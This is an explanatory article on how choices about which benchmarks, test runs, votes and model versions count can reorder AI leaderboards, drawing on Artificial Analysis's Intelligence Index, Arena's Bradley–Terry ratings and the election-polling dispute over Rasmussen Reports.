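# How the Choice of Benchmarks, Runs and Votes Changes AI Rankings

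## How a composite score is built and where someone must choose

An AI leaderboard is a published ranking of AI models, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some leaderboards rank models by a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be 3,000 factual questions or 66 jobs to carry out on a computer's command line, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Other leaderboards rank models by human votes or by a composite index, which combines each model's results on several benchmarks into one number.

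Businesses consult such results when they choose a model, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. According to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026), developers test unreleased versions of their models on Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard, and investors put $150 million into the company behind it at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

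People decide which benchmarks, test runs, votes and model versions count toward each of these rankings. Those decisions can change the calculated scores, and therefore which model comes first.

### From raw results to an index

Statisticians developed the procedure to rank countries, long before AI companies needed it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lays out ten steps, from defining what to measure to presenting the results. For AI models, the five core steps are selecting the benchmarks, running the models on them, normalising the results to a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, documents all five for the firm's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories, each of which counts for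 a quarter of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
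| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The firm runs fourteen other benchmarks, on subjects such as health advice and multilingual questions, but leaves them out of the index. It also leaves out some problems within benchmarks. The index counts only 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A benchmark made up only of such problems would be saturated, meaning that leading models would score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. *Fluid Language Model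 Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation of a model on one benchmark as selection, scoring and aggregation, so scoring each benchmark in an index involves the same kinds of choices as building the index itself.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a benchmark under stated settings. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The harness (the software, prompts and scoring procedure the tester uses to test the model) adds its own limits. On FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis caps a model at 500 turns and, if time runs out, grades the code as it stands. When the firm graded SciCode, a former component, it originally allowed each program 60 seconds. After it raised the limit to 300 seconds, slow but correct programs stopped counting as failures.

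Two testers can therefore use the same tasks and get scores that aren't comparable. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, sends models the original PDF file. Artificial Analysis sends extracted text, plus page images if the model can read them, and uses a different AI model as the judge.

Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under identical conditions. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same graders and scoring criteria for all models. The network brings together government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In its view, whether to use the same prompts depends on what the tester wants to learn, because testers learn little about what a model could do with a better prompt if they use one that works badly for it.

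Normalising is the step that readers of a leaderboard are least likely to notice. Most of the nine results already run from 0 to 100%. AA-Briefcase instead yields an Elo rating, a strength score estimated from pairwise wins and losses, and such a rating has no natural top. The firm converts it with a fixed formula:

normalised score = (rating − 500) / 2000, cut off at 0 and 1

A model with a rating of 1,000 gets 0.25, and every 100 rating points are worth 0.05. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the 100-point index. If the firm had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, they would add 1.5. The range in the formula therefore works as a second weight, which doesn't appear in the weights column. Min–max normalisation, one of nine methods in the OECD handbook, has a different side effect. It gives the weakest entrant on each test 0 and the strongest 1, so a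 model's score depends on which other models are on the list.

The designer must then choose weights, which the handbook calls "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them, and this applies to equal weights too. If Artificial Analysis gave each of its nine benchmarks one ninth of the weight, knowledge work would make up 33% of the index and every other category 22%, because knowledge work has three benchmarks and the others have two. A weighted sum also lets a high score on one benchmark offset a low score on another. In the actual index, one point gained on AA-Briefcase makes up for three points lost on GDP.pdf. A designer who dislikes that can use a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so makes a very low score harder to offset.

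Some indices use a statistical procedure to set the weights. The research group Epoch AI does this for 41 benchmarks, which its staff still had to choose. It puts the benchmarks on one scale by comparing models tested on several of them, much as item response theory estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together. Models get more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks.

### From votes to ratings

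A voting leaderboard is built from people's votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a website, now called Arena, where a visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names.

Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that had met mostly weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this. It assigns each model one rating R and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two ratings:

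P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, a lead of 200 gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. These chances depend only on the difference between the ratings, so the operator is free to shift the whole scale up or down.

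To get ratings from votes, the operator finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. With two models, if A wins 64 of 100 votes, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. With many models, a computer fits all the pairs at once, so even models that were never compared directly get a relative position. Suppose A beats C in 64% of votes and C beats B in 64%. Then A is 200 points above B, and the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating B. Ties usually count as half a win for each side.

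Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game. Elo results can depend on the order in which the votes arrive, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard for questions about the scientific literature, gives this as a reason to prefer Bradley–Terry. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Bradley–Terry assumes that the sample of match-ups is unbiased and that a chain of match-ups links every model to every other. Arena deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that its pair would appear.

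Giving each model a single number is also a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, so the flaw matters more for estimating the odds between an old version and its successor than for ranking models.

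Because each rating has a margin of error, Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the model's place by score alone. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place that the models' confidence intervals allow.

### The four inclusion choices

An inclusion choice is a decision on which benchmarks, runs, votes or model versions count toward a score. Editors choose benchmarks when they design an index and again whenever they revise it, as Artificial Analysis did in September 2026. Testers choose runs and settings: the effort level, the number of attempts, what to do when a company's servers fail in the middle of a test. (Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, and then a person looks at what went wrong.)

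Choosing which votes to count can remove much of the data. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked visitors to compare the results. Visitors cast 1,685 votes in ordinary comparisons. The researchers kept 1,291 after removing noisy votes, including those from people who had not had time to read both answers. They then excluded comparisons in which the models could search the web, because Arena rates those separately. The ratings were based on the remaining 795 votes, or 47% of the original total.

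Adjusting the remaining votes can matter as much. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Huang and colleagues also computed ratings that control for style. Before this adjustment, a reference model from the chip company NVIDIA led the best of the ten by 1,182 to 1,161. Afterward, the two were rated 1,095 and 1,094.

The fourth choice is which model versions to include. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes and be publicly available before it joins the leaderboard, with an exception to the availability rule for announced early releases. A developer can test several unreleased variants under code names and can withdraw a variant before testing ends. Arena may also retire an old version from voting once a newer one in the same series exists.

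Leaving out a benchmark, run or vote is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If an index's weights add up to 1, setting one benchmark's weight to zero and scaling up the others until they add up to 1 again gives the same index as never including that benchmark. An average of five runs gives each run a weight of one fifth, whereas a developer who reports only the best run gives it a weight of 1 and the other four zero. In a Bradley–Terry fit, every vote adds one term to the sum that the computer minimises, and multiplying that term by zero discards the vote. Dropping a model version does this to all of its votes at once. Anyone who builds an index therefore gives every benchmark a weight, even if that weight is zero, as it is for the fourteen benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs but does not count.

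### When a choice reverses the order

Take two models, A and B. Let w_b be the weight of benchmark b, and let d_b be A's score on it minus B's score. A's lead on the index is the weighted sum of these differences:

D = Σ w_b·d_b

A leads when D is positive. Now drop benchmark k. Its contribution w_k·d_k disappears, and dividing by 1 − w_k makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again. The new lead is:

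D′ = (D − w_k·d_k) / (1 − w_k)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on the numerator. B overtakes A exactly when w_k·d_k > D, meaning that benchmark k's contribution to A's lead is larger than the lead itself. This can only happen if B is ahead on the remaining benchmarks taken together.

Adding a benchmark works the other way round. Give the new benchmark n a weight of v and shrink all the old weights by the factor 1 − v:

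D′ = (1 − v)·D + v·d_n

B overtakes A exactly when v·(−d_n) > (1 − v)·D, which means B must beat A on the new benchmark by more than D·(1 − v)/v points.

The following table is invented. Its last column is a leave-one-out test, which recomputes the ranking with one component removed at a time.

| Benchmark (invented) | Weight | Model A | Model B | Difference d | Contribution w·d | A's lead without it |
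|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 72 | 64 | +8 | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| Science | 30% | 54 | 58 | −4 | −1.2 | +3.1 |
| Office work | 20% | 61 | 59 | +2 | +0.4 | +0.75 |
| Factual recall | 20% | 45 | 48 | −3 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Index | 100% | 59.0 | 58.0 | | +1.0 | |

Model A leads by one point. Coding contributes 2.4 points to that lead, so an editor who drops coding puts B ahead by two points. Office work contributes only 0.4, so A still leads without it. Dropping either of the benchmarks on which B does better widens A's lead. If the editor instead keeps all four and adds a fifth at a weight of 10%, B must win it by more than 1.0 × 0.9/0.1 = 9 points to take first place. A ten-point win would put B ahead by a tenth of a point, and an eight-point win would leave A ahead by the same margin. At a weight of 20%, B would need to win by just over four points.

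Both conditions compare one benchmark's contribution with the size of the lead, so close rankings are the easiest to reverse. With weights from the Artificial Analysis index, if two models are one point apart, removing a benchmark with a 15% weight reverses their order when the leader is ahead on it by more than 6.7 points, which could easily happen. For a benchmark with a 5% weight, the gap must exceed 20 points. If the models are five points apart, the gap on the 15% benchmark must be more than 33 points, and removing the 5% benchmark can't reverse the order because even the largest possible gap, 100 points, contributes only five points to the lead.

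Editors often change several benchmarks or weights at once, and the effects add up. If the weights change from w_b to w′_b, with a weight of zero meaning the benchmark is absent, A's lead over B changes by Σ (w′_b − w_b)·d_b. A revision that moves weight from A's strong subjects to B's can therefore reverse a lead that would survive the removal of any single benchmark.

The same comparison of contribution and margin applies to votes. If A beats B by 520 votes to 500 and there are no other models, the rating gap is about seven points. A filter that discards 21 of A's wins and none of B's would put B ahead. With dozens of models on the board, the effect is harder to calculate by hand because a vote between A and a third model also changes A's rating relative to B's.

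## The view that editors should revise an index as models improve

Dropping one benchmark can reverse a close ranking, and Artificial Analysis often drops benchmarks from its Intelligence Index, which it revised eight times between June and November 2026. The firm calls the index the most useful metric in existence for comparing language models. Its staff argue that the index stays useful only if they keep changing it, because old tests become too easy for leading models, developers train models to do well on public ones, and people now give models different work.

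### Why old benchmarks stop working

When the firm launched version 4.0 in January 2026, it removed three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, AIME 2025 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench has puzzles from programming-contest sites. Such tests had become saturated, so buyers could no longer use them to choose between leading models. The firm replaced the three with harder benchmarks, which lowered the best scores on the index from 73 to 50 or below and left room for better models to score higher.

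Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. As they saturate, an index changes even if its editor leaves the list of benchmarks alone. For example, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, had a weight of 6% in June 2026. If every leading model scores between 93% and 95% on a test with that weight, the test can add at most 0.12 points to the gap between any two of them. The other benchmarks then decide the order almost alone, much as if the editor had divided the 6% among them.

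The editor also cannot rely on a timetable, because benchmarks age at very different speeds. The best score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business apps, rose from 68.5% to 78% in the seven weeks after the firm added it in September. The best score on GDP.pdf, added the same week, stayed at 33%.

The second reason is that developers can game a public test by training a model on its questions or similar material, which raises the score without making the model better at anything else. George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said in a June 2026 talk, published as Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, that the firm compares benchmark results with models' actual work so that developers don't pursue higher scores that are unrelated to usefulness. The firm has also shifted weight to held-out test sets, whose questions or answers stay private. On the coding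 benchmark FrontierCode, a scanner checks the record of each attempt, and a model that looked up the solution gets zero.

It is less certain how much gaming distorts a ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to adjust the prices of AI services for quality. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning test material may have reached the training data, barely changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it moved the estimated yearly change in prices by 0.49 log points, a large shift compared with the main estimate, a fall of 0.73 (about 52%). Contamination may therefore affect the distances between models more than their order. However, the data include both weak and strong models, so adjacent models at the top could still swap places despite the high overall agreement.

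The third reason is that people now use models differently. Cameron said that a model often takes 20 to 100 turns on an office task, opening files and checking its own work, and a multiple-choice exam can't measure that. Tasks that a model carries out step by step with tools made up 50% of the index in June 2026, 40% in September and 70% in October.

Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that deciding what to test is also harder than raising a score. Developers know fairly well how to raise a score, he writes, but nobody knows as well how to create meaningful tests of the strongest models. Supporters of editorial revision would add that the decision therefore needs experts who run these tests every week.

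### What entered and left in 2026

Version 4.0 weighted four categories equally: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge. It added GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, the factual test AA-Omniscience and the physics test CritPt. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1. The firm removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models. It also replaced two benchmarks with harder successors and raised the agents category's weight to 34%.

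In the August update, version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade answers on three of the benchmarks and switched a fourth to a corrected version. Most scores changed by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Three weeks earlier, the top three models had been only three points apart.

On 4 September Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. It said models were now improving so fast that it would bring forward parts of version 5. It released version 4.2 that day and version 4.3 three days later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second on version 4.2 and tied for first on version 4.3. Version 5 followed on 27 October.

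| Benchmark | Held out? | v4.1 (16 June) | v4.2 (4 Sept) | v4.3 (7 Sept) | v5 (27 Oct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | No | 20% | 10% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Yes | – | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | No | 14% | 5% | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (business apps) | Yes | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | No | – | 10% | 10% | 5% |
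| Terminal-Bench (command line) | No | 16% | 10% | 10%, harder edition | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | No | 8% | 10% | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | Yes | – | – | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | No | – | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt (physics) | Yes | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10%, hard subset |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | No | 6% | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | No | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10%, refined edition |
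| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | Yes | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15%, revised |
| AA-LCR (sets of long documents) | No | 6% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Held-out share, by the firm's count | | 20% | 40% | 45% | 60% |

By 27 October, nineteen weeks after version 4.1, the firm had removed, replaced or revised every component of the June index. GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in June, no longer had any weight in October.

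Several changes produced the last row of the table. The June weights of the held-out benchmarks add up to 18%, which Artificial Analysis evidently rounds to 20%. In version 4.2, the firm added 15 points with AA-Briefcase and another seven by giving more weight to the two held-out benchmarks it already had. It added five more in version 4.3, when it replaced τ³-Banking with 657 private tasks from the software company Zapier. The last 15 points came from FrontierCode 2.0, which the AI company Cognition released on the same day as version 5 of the index, so outsiders had no time to examine it before it counted toward the total.

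Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR from version 5 without giving a reason for each. All three used public questions, so dropping them fits the firm's stated aim of making the index harder to game.

### The forty physics problems

Editors also choose which parts of a benchmark to include, and the CritPt subset is the clearest case in version 5. More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt, whose 70 test problems resemble small research projects. When it entered the index in January, the best model solved 11.5% of them. The top score on that original edition is still only 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, so saturation wasn't the firm's reason for replacing it.

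For version 5 the firm switched to CritPt v2, in which the physicists had corrected errors and unclear wording. It also let the models write and run code. Under these conditions, seven leading models solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts, so the index counts only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leader of the whole index, scored 61%.

The seven models helped to determine which problems count, and some of them may now compete on those problems. To see what that does, let E be a model's score on the 30 easy problems and H its score on the 40 hard ones. Its score on the full set is:

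F = (30·E + 40·H) / 70

For each of the seven, E is 1 in the runs that the firm used for the selection. Putting that into the formula and solving for H gives:

H = 1.75·F − 0.75

If the firm scores the seven models on those same runs, removing the easy problems can't change their order, because a model with a higher score on the full set (F) also has a higher score on the hard subset (H). But removing them makes every gap between the models 1.75 times as large, so a 10% weight on the hard subset separates the models as much as a 17.5% weight on the full set would.

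Dropping the easy problems can, however, change how the seven models compare with an eighth. Suppose one of the seven solves all 30 easy problems and half of the 40 hard ones, for a full-set score of 71.4%. An eighth model solves 90% of the easy problems and 55% of the hard ones, for a full-set score of 70%. The eighth model is behind on the full set but five points ahead on the hard problems alone. This kind of selection favours models that took no part in it, because it removes only problems that all seven solved, and a new model may have failed some of those.

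Luck also favors the newcomer. If each of the seven solves a problem 98% of the time, the chance that all 35 attempts succeed is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so roughly half of such problems stay in the subset because at least one attempt failed. If the firm also uses those attempts for the scores, the seven average about 96% on the problems that stay, not 98%. The newcomer has no such penalty. A fresh set of runs would remove the penalty, but not the effect of dropping the easy problems.

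Artificial Analysis knows about this kind of bias. Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions partly by testing them on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the firm discourages comparing those models directly with later ones on that test. It gives no such warning for the CritPt subset, where the bias is much milder. Questions entered Humanity's Last Exam only if the older models failed them, whereas the CritPt rule removes a problem only if all seven models solved it every time, so none of the seven loses credit for a problem that it alone could solve.

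Weaker models lose more on the subset. A model that solves 25 of the easy problems and none of the hard ones scores 36% on the full set, and one that solves only five of the easy ones scores 7%, but both score zero on the subset. Readers learn a lot about the leaders from an index of this kind and much less about everyone else. The firm publishes results for all 70 problems separately, so readers can still see the difference.

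### Scores that no longer match

The largest drawback of revising an index is that scores from different versions can't be compared. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in early August and 51 in early September, although the model hadn't changed. Claude Fable 5 fell from 60 to 50 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 47. Subtracting a constant doesn't fix this, because the gap between Fable 5 and Sol grew from one point to three. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports Sol's July score of 59. A reader who compared it with GPT-6 Astra's 53 under version 4.3 would conclude that OpenAI's next model was a step backward, although Astra was six points ahead of Sol under that version. The October revision also widened the measured gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

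The firm could run every old model on every new benchmark, but this is expensive. Cameron said that testing one leading model on the ten benchmarks of version 4.0 cost more than $4,000. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race since 2023, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026, then switched to Epoch AI's index because Artificial Analysis had scored only the newest models under version 5.

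The analyst who writes as datamager pointed out in August 2026 that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, gets new questions every year, yet a score from 2015 is comparable to one from 2025. Datamager used the methods school examiners developed for this to build an AI index with no upper limit, on which the top score among available models rose by nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years.

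In October Artificial Analysis launched its own version, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. The firm describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that readers can compare models released years apart. It estimates the index with item response theory, which requires some models to have taken both the old and the new tests. If those models average 80% on an old test and 40% on a new one, the new test must be harder, and the firm can estimate by how much. It can then place a model that took only the old test on the same scale as one that took only the new test.

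Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the Intelligence Index to compare today's leading models by company and country. This answers much of the complaint about broken comparisons, but the method has weaknesses. If few models have results on both the old and the new tests, the link between those tests is unreliable. A single scale also treats capability as one quantity, even though office work and physics may improve at different rates. Older scores may change too. Epoch AI, which uses a similar method, recalculates its whole index as new results arrive, and earlier scores can shift by a few points.

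### Can outsiders check a private test?

The more a publisher relies on private tests, the less outsiders can verify. Artificial Analysis replies that it publishes its prompts, grading criteria and known limitations, and that anyone can download Stirrup, the harness it uses for several of the benchmarks. It also releases samples, including a public subset of AA-Omniscience adjusted so that models get about the same accuracy and rate of wrong guesses as on the private questions. Researchers can run the public questions and check whether a model's result is close to the published one. If a later model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest its developer had trained on the public ones.

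Outside organisations also provide some of the checking. Zapier made the AutomationBench tasks, Cognition made FrontierCode, and the CritPt team's server grades the physics answers. Artificial Analysis itself built AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the index.

This answer is reasonable on procedure but weaker on errors. AA-LCR had only 100 questions, and in September the firm corrected the answer keys for 16 of them. Anyone could have found those mistakes, because the questions and answers were public. If AA-Omniscience has a similar share of wrong keys, only the firm can find out. Private questions aren't completely private either, because to test a closed model the firm has to send them to a server that runs it, often the developer's own. A developer could in principle collect the questions, though not the answers.

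Outsiders can't tell from a published method why an editor revised an index at a particular time. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and revised the index the next day. The firm had been planning the new components for months, and it argued that each change in versions 4.2 and 4.3 was justified on its own merits. There is no sign that it chose the changes to help any company, but readers have to rely on the firm's own account of its motives.

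## The view that inclusion rules should be fixed in advance: the case of polling averages

An editor who writes the inclusion rules before seeing the results gives readers less reason to wonder about motives. Compilers of election polling averages have argued over such rules for more than a decade. Like the editors of an AI index, they combine many imperfect measurements into one number and must decide which ones to include.

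### How a polling average works

The simplest method is to take the mean of some recent polls, as the US news site RealClearPolitics does. According to *RealClearPolitics*, a profile by the election-forecasting project PollyVote, the site doesn't weight polls by sample size or date, and doesn't adjust for house effects, which are pollsters' consistent leans to one side relative to other pollsters. Even a simple mean depends on who picks the polls. Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages?* (2024) argues that RealClearPolitics picked mostly Republican-friendly polls in 2022 and then shifted its averages further right to allow for past polling errors.

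FiveThirtyEight, the site that Nate Silver founded in 2008, weighted and adjusted its polls. His current site, Silver Bulletin, uses methods descended from those and explains them step by step. It tries to include every professional survey, but it excludes polls from firms that it knows or suspects of faking data, amateur polls on do-it-yourself platforms, results that a pollster has blended with a statistical model, and polls that give people leading information about the candidates before asking for their choice.

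Each remaining poll gets a weight that depends on the pollster's rating, the sample size and the date. The site caps a firm's total weight in a given period and divides it among the firm's polls, so a firm that polls every day can't dominate the average.

Then comes the house-effect adjustment, which works roughly like this:

adjusted margin = reported margin − s × (firm's usual margin − average margin)

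The factor s is close to 0 for a firm with one or two polls and close to 1 for a firm that polls constantly. If a firm usually has Democrats three points further ahead than other firms do, and s is 0.5, the site subtracts 1.5 points from the Democratic lead in each of the firm's polls. Adjusting the polls changes the average, so the site re-estimates the house effects from the new average, adjusts the polls again, and repeats both steps until further rounds bring no improvement.

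Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* (September 2024) put the house effect of Rasmussen Reports, a US polling firm, at 2.6 points toward Republicans and that of Ipsos at 1.9 points toward Democrats. The New York Times/Siena poll had almost none. A Rasmussen poll with Donald Trump one point ahead therefore counted as a 1.6-point lead for Kamala Harris.

These figures depend on the site's choice of zero point. Silver Bulletin sets it using highly rated nonpartisan firms, and the ratings depend partly on how accurate each firm was in past elections.

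### The Rasmussen dispute

In 2023 Disney, which owned FiveThirtyEight through ABC News, laid off most of the site's staff, and Silver's contract ended. ABC News put G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist and election forecaster, in charge. In late June Morris emailed Rasmussen a "final notice" that FiveThirtyEight was considering a ban. Rasmussen Reports published the full text in *ABC News: 'Answer Our Questions -- Or Else!'* (2023). A ban would remove the firm from the site's forecasts, news coverage, pollster ratings, and current and historical averages.

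Morris asked Rasmussen about its relationship with right-leaning outlets, including Fox News and Steve Bannon's show, and whether those outlets suggested poll questions in return for coverage. He asked whether Rasmussen believed, based on its own survey, that the certified result of Arizona's 2022 election for governor was fraudulent. He also asked where it got its phone numbers, who supplied its online panel, which factors it used to weight answers, and how it allowed for not calling cell phones. The deadline was 30 June. The Washington Examiner reported that Rasmussen published the letter instead of answering it.

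Silver objected within days in *Polling averages shouldn't be political litmus tests* (2023). He admitted to disliking both Morris and the firm's controlling shareholder, and made three arguments.

Silver argued that an aggregator shouldn't apply a political test. Many pollsters have strong opinions and friends in politics, he wrote, but unlike most people in politics they also have a track record. Rasmussen's was about average. Its Republican lean had been offset because other polls understated Republicans in 2014, 2016 and 2020. Silver conceded that these were two errors cancelling out, and said that aggregators should use a house-effect adjustment to deal with this.

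Silver also objected to removing Rasmussen from past averages. Changing published averages makes them less reliable as a historical record and can mislead anyone who uses them to build a forecasting model. Cleaning old data with hindsight removes errors that nobody could have spotted at the time, so the model looks more accurate on past elections than it will be on the next one.

The third argument was that an aggregator, which deals with hundreds of pollsters in a campaign, needs what Silver called a "consistent and legible set of rules". Judging firms one at a time takes too long, and it lets in the aggregator's biases toward a party or toward whatever makes the model look smart. Silver thought most of Morris's questions about methods were nitpicks that one could raise with almost any pollster.

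Morris's case rested on minimum standards of disclosure and ethics. In the letter, he wrote that failing to answer questions about methods was grounds for a ban, and that a FiveThirtyEight reporter had already asked Rasmussen three times. In a public reply, he said that most media organizations ask pollsters detailed questions, and that aggregators should probably publish the answers and use them to judge how large a poll's errors might be. In *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*, he later described a general system that rated 540 polling organizations on both accuracy and openness about methods, and said that FiveThirtyEight should show its work if it expected pollsters to show theirs.

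The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked with both men, thought their positions were closer than they sounded (*What data to include in an analysis?*, 2023). FiveThirtyEight's rules under Silver had already required pollsters to answer basic questions about their methods. Someone still has to decide which questions are basic and which answers are good enough, so Gelman doubted that any inclusion rule could be free of judgment.

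On the political test, Gelman sided partly with Morris. He thought the problem with Rasmussen was its promotion of false claims about election results, not its conservative friends. He also argued that Silver's remedy, subtracting a house effect, works only if the lean is steady, and there is no reason to expect a steady lean if someone is manipulating the poll. He did not mind aggregators revising old averages if they did so openly, for example by keeping the excluded polls in the database with a flag.

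FiveThirtyEight dropped Rasmussen in March 2024. The New Republic's *Major Conservative Poll Cited by Media Secretly Worked With Trump Team* (2024) reports that FiveThirtyEight said the firm had failed to meet its standards for objectivity and methodology. An outsider can check whether a firm has published its weighting factors, but objectivity is much harder to check, so Silver's first objection still applies to the objectivity part of the decision.

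Six months later the group American Muckrakers published emails in which, it said, Rasmussen shared results with Trump's advisers before the public saw them. This is the kind of undisclosed tie that Morris had asked about, but it doesn't mean that the polls were wrong. Rasmussen's last national poll of 2024 had Trump ahead by three points, and he won the popular vote by about 1.5. In 2012 its last poll had Mitt Romney a point ahead, and Barack Obama won by almost four. Because a firm can be both secretive and accurate, an aggregator has to decide whether openness or accuracy matters more.

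Silver's rules have since moved somewhat toward Morris's. Silver Bulletin may classify a pollster as partisan if it has a history of working for campaigns without saying so, and its rules for the 2026 midterm campaign applied that label to Rasmussen and Trafalgar Group. In its average of polls on which party voters want in Congress, Silver Bulletin initially assumes that a partisan poll favors its own side by 1.7 points, and it doesn't let such polls influence the reference point for other firms. Silver still includes Rasmussen with a penalty, whereas Morris gave it a weight of zero.

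### Did partisan polls move the averages?

The dispute over Rasmussen concerned one firm, but in 2022 and 2024 Democrats accused Republican-aligned firms of "flooding the zone" by publishing many favorable polls to pull the averages toward their candidates.

The New Republic's *“Red Wave” Redux* (2024) reported an episode that seemed to confirm the theory that Republican-aligned pollsters were trying to move the averages. After FiveThirtyEight's North Carolina average swung back to Trump in September, a supporter celebrated on X, and the Republican-friendly pollster Quantus Insights replied, "You're welcome." The firm later denied that it had meant to move the average. Simon Rosenberg, a Democratic strategist and the theory's best-known proponent, listed 27 pollsters as Republican-aligned, including Echelon Insights, which FiveThirtyEight and Silver Bulletin both rated highly.

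Several analysts tested the claim by recalculating the averages without the disputed polls. This is a leave-one-out test that removes a whole group of pollsters at once.

| Race | Recalculated by | With Republican-aligned polls | Without them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, Senate, last two weeks of 2022 | Split Ticket | Oz (R) +0.5 | Fetterman (D) +1.9 | Fetterman +4.9 |
| National, president, October 2024 | Silver Bulletin | Harris +3.0 | Harris +3.4 | Trump +1.5 |
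| Pennsylvania, president, 22 October 2024 | FiveThirtyEight | Trump +0.3 | about Harris +0.5 | Trump +1.7 |

In both Pennsylvania races, the disputed polls determined who led the average, because they shifted it by 2.4 points in 2022 and 0.8 in 2024, more than the lead in each race. But across the 2022 Senate races, partisan polls moved the averages toward Republicans by only 0.3 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Split Ticket found no other Senate or governor's race in which leaving them out would have corrected which candidate led. In Wisconsin, the average of nonpartisan polls was less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's.

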